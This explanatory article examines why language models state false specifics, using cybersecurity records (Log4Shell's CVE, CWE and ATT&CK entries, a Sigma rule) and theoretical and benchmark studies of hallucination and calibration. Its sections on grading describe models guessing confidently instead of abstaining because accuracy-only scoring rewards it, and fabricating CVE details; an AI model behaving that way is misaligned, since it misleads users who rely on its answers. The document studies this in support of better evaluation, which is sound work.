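# Factual and structural accuracy of language models in specialised fields, with cybersecurity as the main example

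## What it means for a language model's answer to be correct

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. The models behind chatbots and coding assistants are neural networks called transformers. Developers train them on very large collections of documents and then tune them to answer requests. Lawyers, doctors, engineers and security analysts use these models for technical work, where an answer often depends on one exact detail, such as a case number, a dose or the version of a program.

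Fluent wording is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, because a modern model's false statements read as smoothly as its true ones. Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that the errors of older, simpler models were easier to catch because the text around them was often nonsense. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a "hallucination", although some researchers dislike the word because it attributes perception to software.

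### How a model produces text

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A model that groups digits in threes would cut "CVE-2021-44228", the public identifier of a well-known software flaw, into pieces such as "CVE", "-", "202", "1", "-", "442" and "28". Each token becomes a list of numbers. The transformer passes these lists through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones. These calculations use the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers set during training.

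At the last position the network outputs a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), with the sum running over every token j

T is a setting called temperature. The lower it is, the more the probability is concentrated on the top-scoring token. The software then selects either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It stops when it selects a token that marks the end of the answer or reaches a length limit.

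Suppose a model is completing "CVE-2021-" and assigns "442" a probability of 0.7, then "28" a probability of 0.9 (both figures are invented). It will produce the full number, 44228, with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. In the other 37% of runs it will produce a different number, quite possibly 45046, which belongs to another flaw in the same software, and a reader can't tell from the text alone which number is correct.

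No step in this loop checks the answer against an official list or any other record of facts. The parameters carry traces of the training text, so the model will often correctly reproduce a number that thousands of web pages repeat, but training also produces some false details. Models that "reason" before they answer use the same loop to generate a long working text. When developers connect a model to a search engine or a database, other software retrieves the text and adds it to the input as more tokens, but the model's answer can still differ from that text.

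### Four properties that come apart

People who call an answer correct may mean that it agrees with the world, that it agrees with the document in front of them, that their software accepts it, or that they would get it again tomorrow. An invented case keeps these apart. A vendor publishes the following note:

> Harrow Mail Gateway 3.0 to 3.4 lets a remote attacker read files on the server by placing "../" sequences in a download link. Version 3.5 fixes the flaw.

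An analyst asks a model to turn a note into a record with the product's name, the first safe version, a number for the weakness type and a one-line summary.

*Factual accuracy* is agreement between a statement and the world, or the authoritative registry. Suppose the vendor's note wrongly says that a repair works from version 3.5, when it works only from 3.6. The model's record gives 3.5, which matches the note. The ticketing software loads the record, and the model produces the same one in twenty repetitions. The record is still false, and an administrator who relies on it leaves the server exposed.

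*Factual consistency* is agreement between a statement and the source text or evidence that the model received. Suppose the note is right, and the model's summary adds that criminals already exploit the flaw, a fact that was in the training text. The addition is true, but the note does not support it, and a reader who has only the note cannot tell it from an invention. Alansari and Luqman give a similar case, in which a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds a manuscript date that the reference text does not contain. The usual protection is grounding, which means tying each claim to evidence that someone can inspect, such as a log line or a registry entry.

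*Structural correctness* is conformity to a required format. A person can easily read a record whose version field contains "3.5 or later", but the import fails if the receiving software accepts only a bare number. Alansari and Luqman have no separate category for such errors, which would count in their scheme as "instruction inconsistency", one kind of unfaithful answer. Structural correctness deserves separate treatment in security work because a program often handles the output before any person reads it. Developers can also force a model's output into a given format, but this doesn't make the contents of the fields more accurate.

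*Repeatability* means that a model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. One run labels the flaw CWE-22, the catalogue number for path traversal, and the next labels it CWE-23, a narrower entry for relative path traversal. Both labels are true and follow from the "../" in the note, and the software accepts both. But a chart that counts flaws by label will show a change even though the flaws are the same. Selecting the most probable token every time removes most of this variation, though small rounding differences between runs can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. A repeatable answer can also be false, because a model can return the same wrong number every time.

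The four also differ in what it takes to check them. Checking structure takes only a parser, and repeatability only a second run. To check consistency, a person or program must compare the answer with the source line by line. Checking accuracy requires an authority outside both the model and the source, and such authorities exist for software flaws.

### Log4Shell in the security catalogues

Log4j is an open-source library that Java programs use to write log files. In 2021 Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team discovered that it acted on certain expressions inside the text it logged. An attacker could send a web server a request containing an expression that began with `${jndi:ldap:`, followed by the address of a machine the attacker controlled. When the server logged the request, Log4j contacted that machine, loaded code from it and ran the code. The flaw soon became known as Log4Shell.

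The formal name of the Log4Shell vulnerability is CVE-2021-44228. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public identifier for one known software vulnerability. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the list, and according to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, more than 460 organisations now assign numbers. Each number consists of a year and a serial number, so nobody can work it out from a description of the flaw. The official record, the CVE Program's *Apache Log4j2 JNDI features do not protect against attacker controlled LDAP* (2021), shows that the Apache Software Foundation, which publishes Log4j, reserved the number on 26 November 2021 and published the entry on 10 December. The entry includes a severity score of 10 out of 10.

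Even this authoritative record is inconsistent. Its description covers versions "through 2.15.0", while its structured version field marks 2.15.0 as unaffected. Both are defensible, since 2.15.0 switched the dangerous behaviour off by default and only 2.16.0 removed it. The description has also changed over time. The change history in NIST's *CVE-2021-44228*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, shows it covering versions up to 2.14.1 on 13 December 2021 and up to 2.15.0 by 16 December. In January 2022 Apache excluded three security releases from the range. Training text from those weeks contains all of these versions, so a grader who asks whether 2.15.0 is vulnerable has to decide which field to use, and from which date.

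CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogue of types of weakness that analysts use to classify individual vulnerabilities. Authorities disagree on how to classify Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228). Apache's record lists CWE-502 (deserialization of untrusted data), CWE-400 (uncontrolled resource consumption) and CWE-20 (improper input validation). *CVE-2021-44228* (2021), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists only CWE-20. MITRE allows analysts to assign expression language injection (MITRE's *CWE-917*) to real vulnerabilities, and a copy of its data in GCVE's *CWE-917* gives Log4Shell as the observed example, but Apache's record omits CWE-917. A test that accepts only one answer would therefore mark some reasonable answers wrong.

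ATT&CK, also from MITRE, catalogues attackers' techniques and groups them under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate goals. Log4Shell falls under technique T1190, which MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018) defines as exploiting a weakness in an internet-facing system to get into a network. The page names a campaign in which the hacking group APT41 used Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228) this way. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities CVE-2021-44228* also links Log4Shell to T1190 and adds four techniques that may follow a break-in, including encrypting the victim's data and hijacking its computing power. An analyst who asks a model for "the technique" behind Log4Shell should therefore expect T1190, but should expect a list of techniques when asking about a whole intrusion.

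ATT&CK identifiers are exact, but their meanings can change between versions of the catalogue. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April records that version 19 split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Elastic, which makes log-search software, warns in its guidance *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* that Stealth inherited the old identifier, TA0005. A model that expands TA0005 as "Defense Evasion" is giving an answer that stopped being correct on 28 April 2026.

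Catalogues describe flaws and behaviour in general. An indicator is a trace of a particular attack that defenders can search for or block, such as the network address of a server that distributed malicious code, or the hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a file it delivered. Information about attackers and attacks that is prepared for defenders is called threat intelligence, and STIX is a standard machine-readable format for sharing it. A STIX file consists of objects, each with a type, a unique identifier and timestamps. One object might hold CVE-2021-44228, another an attacker's address, and a third could link the two by including their identifiers. If either identifier is mistyped, the link fails, even if the facts in both objects are accurate. MITRE distributes ATT&CK as STIX data. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October reports 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks.

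A Sigma rule is a detection rule in an open format that converter programs translate into the query languages of different log systems. *Log4j RCE CVE-2021-44228 Generic* (Roth, 2021) is a Sigma rule for Log4Shell, published on the day the CVE record appeared. It applies to web server logs and contains 23 search strings, many of them disguised spellings that attackers use to hide the word "jndi". Two further strings identify harmless traffic from a security scanner. The rule's condition, `keywords and not filter`, triggers an alert when a log line contains any of the 23 strings and neither of the scanner's. Without the word "not", the rule would still be valid Sigma, but it would ignore real attacks and report only the scanner. Parsing the rule would not reveal this error, but running it on recorded attacks would. Splunk's *Java* is a suitable set of Log4Shell attack logs, recorded on 13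 December 2021, that anyone can replay.

### Precision, recall, calibration and abstention

Most tests of models in this field amount to counting. For example, an expert finds eight indicators in a threat report, and a model lists ten, six of which are on the expert's list.

Precision is the share of reported items that are right, here 6/10 = 0.60. Recall is the share of right items that the model reports, here 6/8 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a model cannot get a high F1 just by listing as many items as possible. F1 counts false items and missed items equally, but users rarely consider them equally bad. On a list of addresses to block automatically, precision matters more because one false entry can cut off a legitimate service. Recall matters more in a search for an intruder who may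 still be inside the network, because missing an item is more dangerous than reporting a false one.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose the model attached 90% confidence to six of its ten items, of which five were right, and 50% to the other four, of which one was right. It was right 83% and 25% of the time, so it was somewhat overconfident in the first group and badly overconfident in the second. Researchers often summarise calibration as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size, with zero being perfect. Here the average gap is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.14.

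Confidence figures that are too high can still be useful if they rank the items roughly by how likely they are to be correct. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. If the model abstains on the four doubtful items, it reports six, of which five are right. Precision rises to 0.83, recall drops to 0.63 and F1 improves slightly, to 0.71. Abstaining removes three false indicators and one true one, which most analysts would accept. If the test counted only correct items, the model's score would fall from six to five.

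### Security as a test field

Cybersecurity suits the study of these errors because much of it can be checked without an expert's opinion. The registries are public, so a short program can check whether a CVE or ATT&CK number matches its entry, without an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output). Detection rules can be run on a recorded attack to see whether they fire.

Cybersecurity also produces a very large number of new facts. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from a research group that tracks AI trends, counts 17,223 new CVE records in November 2026, or about 574 a day, compared with 3,009 in November 2025. Much of the growth came after April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that could find vulnerabilities on its own. Reporting practices also affect these counts. In 2024, for example, Linux began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of old bug fixes.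 New records are useful for testing because every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training text contains little or nothing. A question about last week's vulnerability therefore shows whether a model looks facts up or makes up a plausible number.

The rise in reported vulnerabilities is also leaving gaps in the data used to check models' answers. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that the agency's staff add severity scores, CWE labels and lists of affected products to CVE records. Since 15 April 2026, they have done so only for priority cases, such as flaws that attackers are known to exploit and software that the federal government uses. The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST attributed the change to a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. Epoch AI counted 1,493 records from November 2026 that had no severity score. A test built on those records can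 check whether a model gives the right CVE number, but not whether it judges the flaw's severity correctly, because there is no official score for comparison.

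## Why training on text produces false specifics

A CVE number can't be worked out from the flaw it identifies, so a language model can give the right one only if its training text contained the number or other software supplies it. Some wrong numbers come from training text that is mistaken or out of date, but mathematical results since 2024 show that models would produce false details even if every training document were accurate and the world never changed.

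Most of the mathematics concerns base models, which have only been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. One aim of the later tuning, called post-training, is often to reduce false statements.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones. A systematic fact follows from a rule, as 572 < 120523 does, so a model can get it right without having seen it in training. The paper's example of an arbitrary fact is that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If the training text doesn't mention the lunch, a model can't infer it from the rest of the text. CVE numbers are arbitrary. CWE labels are more systematic, since "../" in a download link suggests path traversal in any product.

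Their setting is deliberately favourable to the model. The training set is *n* documents drawn independently from a fixed source. Each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and every fact is true. The trained model then generates statements without a prompt, and the hallucination rate is the share of those statements that are false.

The rate depends on the *missing mass*, which is the probability that the next document from the same source would state a fact absent from the training set. Nobody can observe this directly, but Alan Turing found a simple estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953:

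missing mass ≈ (number of facts that appear exactly once) / *n*

This works because removing a random training document removes its fact from the training data only when that fact appeared exactly once. The share of once-seen facts is therefore the share of documents that add something new to all the others, which is a good guide to how often the next document will contain a new fact.

Suppose 10,000 training documents each state one vulnerability fact, such as the CVE number of a particular flaw. Of these, 2,000 state a fact that appears nowhere else, and the other 8,000 repeat 900 better-known facts. The estimated missing mass is 2,000/10,000 = 0.20, so about one new document in five would contain an unseen fact. Dividing by the 2,900 distinct facts would instead give the share of those facts that appear only once, which is 69%.

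### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala apply the idea of calibration to whole statements. They group statements to which the model gives the same probability, then compare that probability with the statements' average probability in the source. Miscalibration, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the total probability that would have to move to make the two match in every group.

In the example, unseen facts make up 20% of what the source will state next, so a calibrated model must put about 20% of its probability on unseen statements. Suppose ten billion unseen statements are plausible and 7,000 of them are true. Nothing in the training text distinguishes the true ones, and the false ones outnumber them by more than a million to one, so almost all of the 20% falls on false statements. About one in five statements generated from these probabilities will therefore be false.

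The exact result has three corrections. With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 3F/(δH) − √(6 ln(6/δ) / *n*)

F is the number of true statements and H the number of plausible false ones. For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01. In the example, the third term is then about 0.0003, and the last term, which allows for chance in the choice of documents, is 0.062. The guaranteed minimum rate for a perfectly calibrated model is therefore 13.8%, down from 20% before the corrections. With a million documents and the same once-seen share, the minimum would be 19.4%.

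The lower bound allows a miscalibrated model to avoid false statements. For example, a model that only repeats facts from its training set never makes a false statement in this setting. It gives zero probability to statements that make up 20% of new text, so its miscalibration is at least 0.20 and the bound falls to zero. Pretraining penalises such a model because it predicts text less well.

The result assumes that plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, which is easy to accept for CVE numbers, and that the training text gives no clue about which unseen statements are true or common. Real data often break the second assumption. For example, the year in a CVE number follows roughly from the date of the flaw. Kalai and Vempala prove weaker versions for worlds that contain some clues, and they concede that the messiness of real text might reduce the minimum rate. They also show that the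 general bound cannot be made much stronger, because a program that memorises the seen facts and spreads a probability equal to the once-seen share evenly over everything else is almost perfectly calibrated and has a hallucination rate no higher than that share.

The theory also fails to explain some well-known errors. Authors, publishers and indexes repeat article titles many times, so few references should appear only once in the training text, yet models became notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since the parameters have to encode many other things. Vulnerabilities call for the same caution, because several databases copy each CVE record, which raises the number of repeats, while developers remove duplicates from training text, which lowers it. Without a count of what remains, nobody can use the formula to predict a model's error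 rate for CVE numbers, so the rate has to be measured.

### Testing the relationship

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The facts were film records with six fields, such as actor, director and year. Each model trained on 10,000 records and generated 10,000 more. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The rate stayed below that share because miscalibration rose too.

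Miao and Kearns then changed miscalibration while keeping the once-seen share fixed. They gave some training records extra weight, which made the model overconfident about them. In some runs with 5,000 training records, giving extra weight to 312 of them halved the hallucination rate.

They repeated the test on two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, all small transformers with designs from 2020 or earlier. They trained the models on 10,000 invented biographies, with the once-seen share ranging from 15.5% to 99.8%. In the main run, which used the smaller T5 and a share of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions, such as a person's birthday, stayed about the same as before the change, though it would have kept improving slowly under ordinary training.

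In the GPT-2 models, by contrast, repetition late in training increased the hallucination rate, while repetition early in training reduced it by 8–10%. Today's chatbots resemble GPT-2 more than T5, so the experiments support the predicted link between rare facts and false statements better than they support repetition as a remedy. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start inserting the repeated facts where they don't belong.

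If miscalibration can reduce hallucination, a developer might hope to remove the problem by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this is not enough. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. In the Kalai–Vempala setting a false statement is always absent from the data, so hallucination requires innovation. They prove that the converse almost always holds as well. With probability at least 1 − δ,

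hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K / (δU))

K is the largest possible number of true statements, and U is the number of unseen statements. With K at 10,000, U at ten billion and δ at 0.01, the bracket equals 0.9999. If 5% of a model's statements are new, almost all of that 5% is false, whether or not the model is calibrated. Miscalibration helps only when it moves probability back onto statements from the training data, as happened with the repeated biographies.

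Kalai and Vempala had to assume that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency, to stop one of their correction terms from growing with the size of the training set. Without this assumption, their bound became uninformative for very large training sets, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's innovation bound rules this out because it does not depend on the amount of data. More text can still reduce the number of facts missing from the training data, but it does not make the remaining new statements any more likely to be true.

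Das and Srivastava's own experiment is a weak test. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews, and human and machine judges decided whether each generated text could be a review. Innovation and hallucination rates rose and fell together, but a text can read like a review without being true. The theorem also covers only arbitrary facts, so it doesn't rule out innovation without error in other cases, such as correctly completing a new sum. Das and Srivastava note that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

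### Generating is harder than judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account that also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. It connects generating text to the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Imagine a quiz in which half of the statements come from true text and half come at random from all the plausible falsehoods. The task is to label each statement "valid" or "error". Any language model can serve as a quiz-taker, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If E is the number of plausible falsehoods, the rule is to label a statement "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

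generation error ≥ 2 × quiz error − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ now stands for a simple form of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of true text.

The factor of two comes from comparing the cost of each kind of quiz mistake with its effect on generated text:

- **A falsehood labelled "valid".** Falsehoods fill half of the quiz, so each one counts for 1/(2E) of the quiz error. But the model gives this one a probability above 1/E, so it generates the falsehood more than twice as often as that.
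- **A true statement labelled "error".** Suppose such statements make up a share *q* of true text. They add *q*/2 to the quiz error. A calibrated model puts about *q* of its own probability on statements below the threshold. At most V of those are true, and each has a probability of 1/E or less, so all but V/E of that probability goes to falsehoods.

If one-fifth of true text concerns facts that the training set lacks, the quiz-taker can do no better than guess at random on that fifth, so its quiz error is 10%. Doubling that error gives the earlier figure of 20%.

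The quiz is useful because researchers already know many reasons why classifiers fail. One reason is that the model is the wrong kind for the task. A trigram model, standard in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. It can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" when the pronoun comes earlier in the sentence, so it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. In a modern example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it processes tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Such reasoning can fix a counting error, but it can't recover a CVE number that the training text never contained.

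The quiz argument also applies when users ask questions and when the training text includes honest answers of "I don't know", so adding such answers does not remove the problem. However, this version needs far more data before it guarantees anything. With 10,000 training examples, its allowance for chance is 0.90, which is larger than the entire 20%. The allowance falls to about 0.015 only with 100 million examples.

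All these bounds are informative only if base models are well calibrated, and there is good reason to expect that they are. Pretraining minimises a penalty that grows when the model gives low probability to the text that comes next. If the model gave too much or too little probability to all the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the mismatch. The limited evidence from a large model is consistent with this. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

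### Why grading rewards guesses

Post-training can make a model less calibrated but also less prone to false statements, so something else must explain why finished products still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they checked, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

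Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when *p*(1 − t) > (1 − *p*)t, which simplifies to *p* > t. The penalty therefore sets a confidence threshold, and the best policy is to answer only when *p* is above t.

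| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

An analyst who wants a list of leads might accept a threshold of 0.5, but 0.9 is more sensible for addresses that a firewall will block automatically.

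Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the effect of scoring on four leading models from late 2025. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and a safeguard in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the answers disagree.

With ordinary questions, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% correct to 61%, and GPT-5 from 49% to 42%. But the scores with a penalty of 1 imply that wrong answers fell much further, from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a change that removes about two-thirds of the errors. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried.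 (With no penalty, the safeguard chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

The same experiment showed considerable overconfidence. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" every time would have beaten them. Stating the penalty made the models abstain more often, but not often enough.

These results show that accuracy scores penalise a useful safeguard. The researchers did not compare models trained under different scoring rules, so the results don't establish how much of the hallucination in current products comes from developers trying to raise such scores. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that responds well to explicit penalties may still guess too readily in everyday use.

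### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the claim, often made in news articles and research papers, that hallucination is inevitable, although their title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, seems to support it. Their bound applies to any system that is calibrated in the sense they define, whether or not it is a transformer, so changing the architecture alone would not avoid it, but giving up calibration can. Kalai and colleagues give the trivial example of a program that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, also says that hallucination is not inevitable because models can abstain, but accepts that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no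 available answer.

Those who hold the stronger view use a different argument. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses diagonalisation, a technique from the theory of computation. It lists every computable model, pairs each with a different question, and defines the correct answer to that question as something other than what the model outputs. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once, and a more elaborate pairing makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. This holds regardless of architecture, training or prompting. Using a second model to check the first doesn't help, because the checker is also on the list.

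The database program is on that list too, and it often outputs "I don't know". The theorem applies to it only if abstention counts as an error, which is not what most people mean by hallucination. The argument also gives no error rate. Infinitely many questions can still be a vanishingly small share of what users ask, and the proof defines the answers to its questions specifically so that the models get them wrong. Suzuki and colleagues accept both the theorem and this limit in the title of their paper, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

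Other versions of the stronger view are harder to dismiss. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) bases the claim on an open world, where a model keeps encountering cases its training did not cover. The database program avoids errors only by refusing nearly everything, so it would be of little use as a general assistant. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite proofs of a trade-off between validity and breadth. For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

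Limited memory is a further difficulty. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) treats hallucination as a problem of membership testing, which means deciding whether an item belongs to a stored set. For example, a program might save space by storing only a ten-bit fingerprint of each flaw's CVE number. There are 1,024 possible fingerprints, so a random wrong number has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching, and about 98 out of 100,000 wrong numbers would pass as correct. The program can't abstain on those because it can't distinguish them from the correct number. A language model that compresses a vast body of text into its parameters may have the same problem. If so, telling it to abstain when unsure will prevent only some of its errors.

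A system that has to answer a wide range of questions from memory will probably make some false statements, but a system can avoid them if it is allowed to refuse questions and can check its answers against a complete record. CVE numbers allow this safer design because software can look them up in a public registry. Kalai and colleagues point out, however, that a search sometimes finds nothing useful, and a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" then still rewards the model for making up an answer.

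## Recalling vulnerability records and attack-technique numbers

A language model without a search tool must answer questions about CVE records from its parameters. In some tests, the model must state the contents of a record. In others, it reads a description of the flaw and assigns a label or a severity score, which is a different task because the description contains much of the answer.

### Questions about the record itself

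*Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (2025) tested ChatGPT by having it write security advisories from CVE numbers, then identify the number behind each of its own advisories. In 6% of the cases that began with a real number, it returned a fake one. It also couldn't reliably tell real CVE numbers from fake ones. The test is lenient because a model can describe the wrong flaw and still pass by linking that description back to the original number.

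*HalluCVE* (2026), from an engineering journal at King Mongkut's Institute of Technology Ladkrabang in Thailand, is a broader benchmark. It tests five models on 1,000 CVE entries from 2022 to 2026, some from before the models' knowledge cutoffs and some from after. All five models hallucinated widely. For vulnerabilities after the cutoff, the fabrication rate reached 100%, and the models often answered with high confidence when they should have declined.

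For vulnerabilities published after a model's training cutoff, the rate of invented answers mostly measures how often the model abstains, because without a search tool it has no other safe answer. If it abstains 30% of the time, it will invent something in roughly the other 70%, however much it knows about older flaws. The wording of the prompt therefore strongly affects the rate. In a related set of security tests, the *AthenaBench* prompts (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) require the model to finish with "Answer:" and an identifier, and give it no way to decline. A model that follows such a prompt has to guess whenever it doesn't know. Models abstain more often when the question states a penalty for errors, so a rate of 100% under one prompt is not a fixed property of the model.

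The training cutoff also causes models to give outdated answers, such as the range of affected Log4j versions reported in the first days after Log4Shell became public. These can be harder to catch than invented answers because old web pages contain them.

Models do much better on new vulnerabilities when the prompt describes them. Alam and colleagues gave GPT-4o, released in May 2024, descriptions of 2,000 flaws published between January and July 2025. It chose the recorded CWE label for 71.3% of them. In *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2026) ask why models are better at deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first when the vulnerabilities date from after the models' cutoff. This is consistent with *HalluCVE*, since a model can judge urgency from information in the prompt.

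### What a hallucination index measures

*HalluCVE* also gives each model a Hallucination Index. The averages ranged from 0.480 to 0.820, with higher values meaning more hallucination. The index draws on four signals:

- **Entailment.** A program trained to judge whether one text follows from another scores the answer.
- **Lexical alignment.** The wording of the answer is compared with that of the facts.
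- **Self-reflection.** An LLM judge assesses the answer.
- **Consensus divergence.** This is the extent to which the models' answers differ from one another.

An index of 0.480 does not mean that 48% of the answers were false. Combining the signals can even put a true answer below a false one. The figures in this example are invented, and the four signals have equal weight:

| Signal (0 = no sign of hallucination, 1 = strong sign) | True answer in unusual words | Standard wording with a false version number |
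|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Lexical alignment | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Self-reflection | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Consensus divergence | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Disagreement between models is the weakest of the four signs that an answer is false. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench*, a public record of how five models answered a 2024 benchmark, includes a question about a flaw that let attackers import arbitrary files into the database CrateDB. The official label is CWE-22, path traversal. Only Llama-3-8B, the weakest of the five models overall, gave that label, and the other four each gave a different one. Judged by agreement between models, the correct answer would have seemed no more trustworthy than the rest.

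Agreement between models can also mislead, because a wrong answer that several models share will look correct when their answers are compared. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the larger models tended to make mistakes on the same multiple-choice questions.

### The tasks in CTIBench

CTIBench tests threat intelligence through five tasks. Only some of the multiple-choice questions ask for pure recall.

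| Task | What the model receives | What it must return | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A question with four options | One letter | 2,500 |
| Root-cause mapping | A CVE description from 2024 | A CWE number | 1,000 |
| Severity prediction | A CVE description from 2024 | A severity vector | 1,000 |
| Technique extraction | A description of malware | All matching ATT&CK techniques | 60 |
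| Attribution | A threat report with the attacker's name removed | The name of the group | 50 |

The severity vector comes from CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The vector records eight judgements about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, whether a user has to do something first, and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. A fixed formula converts these judgements into a score from 0 to 10. CTIBench uses software for this conversion, so poor arithmetic does not affect a model's result. It then reports the average distance between the model's scores and the official ones.

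This measure can hide a factual error. One flaw in the test lets a local attacker crash a device, which affects availability. GPT-3.5 said the flaw affects integrity, as if the attacker could alter data. The formula gives the two kinds of damage equal weight, so both vectors score 4.4 and the measured error is zero. Stanford AIMS Lab compares whole vectors, so it marks the answer wrong.

For technique extraction, Alam and colleagues give the example of Janicab, a program that spied on Mac users. It recorded sound (T1123) and took screenshots (T1113), used a scheduled job to keep running (T1053), and carried a valid Apple developer signature to get past security checks (T1553). A model that finds three of these four techniques and adds no false ones has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86, but it scores zero if the test requires the complete set.

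### Scores from 2024 to 2026

AthenaBench, the successor to CTIBench, uses newer data and removes duplicate vulnerability descriptions. Models must name one technique for each attack scenario instead of a full list, and a new task has them choose defences from ATT&CK's list of mitigations. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Berriche, Shalby and colleagues reran both benchmarks in April and May 2026 with standardised prompts and marking. The models they tested include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which now have stronger successors.

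| Benchmark and task | Best score at first publication | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 71.0% (GPT-4) | 78.5% | 84.1% |
| CTIBench, CVE to CWE | 72.0% (GPT-4) | 74.2% | 75.4% |
| CTIBench, average severity error | 1.09 points (Gemini 1.5) | 1.02 points | 0.81 points |
| CTIBench, attribution | 52% (GPT-4, Llama 3 70B) | 70% | 82% |
| AthenaBench, multiple choice | 92.0% (GPT-5) | 91.0% | 92.8% |
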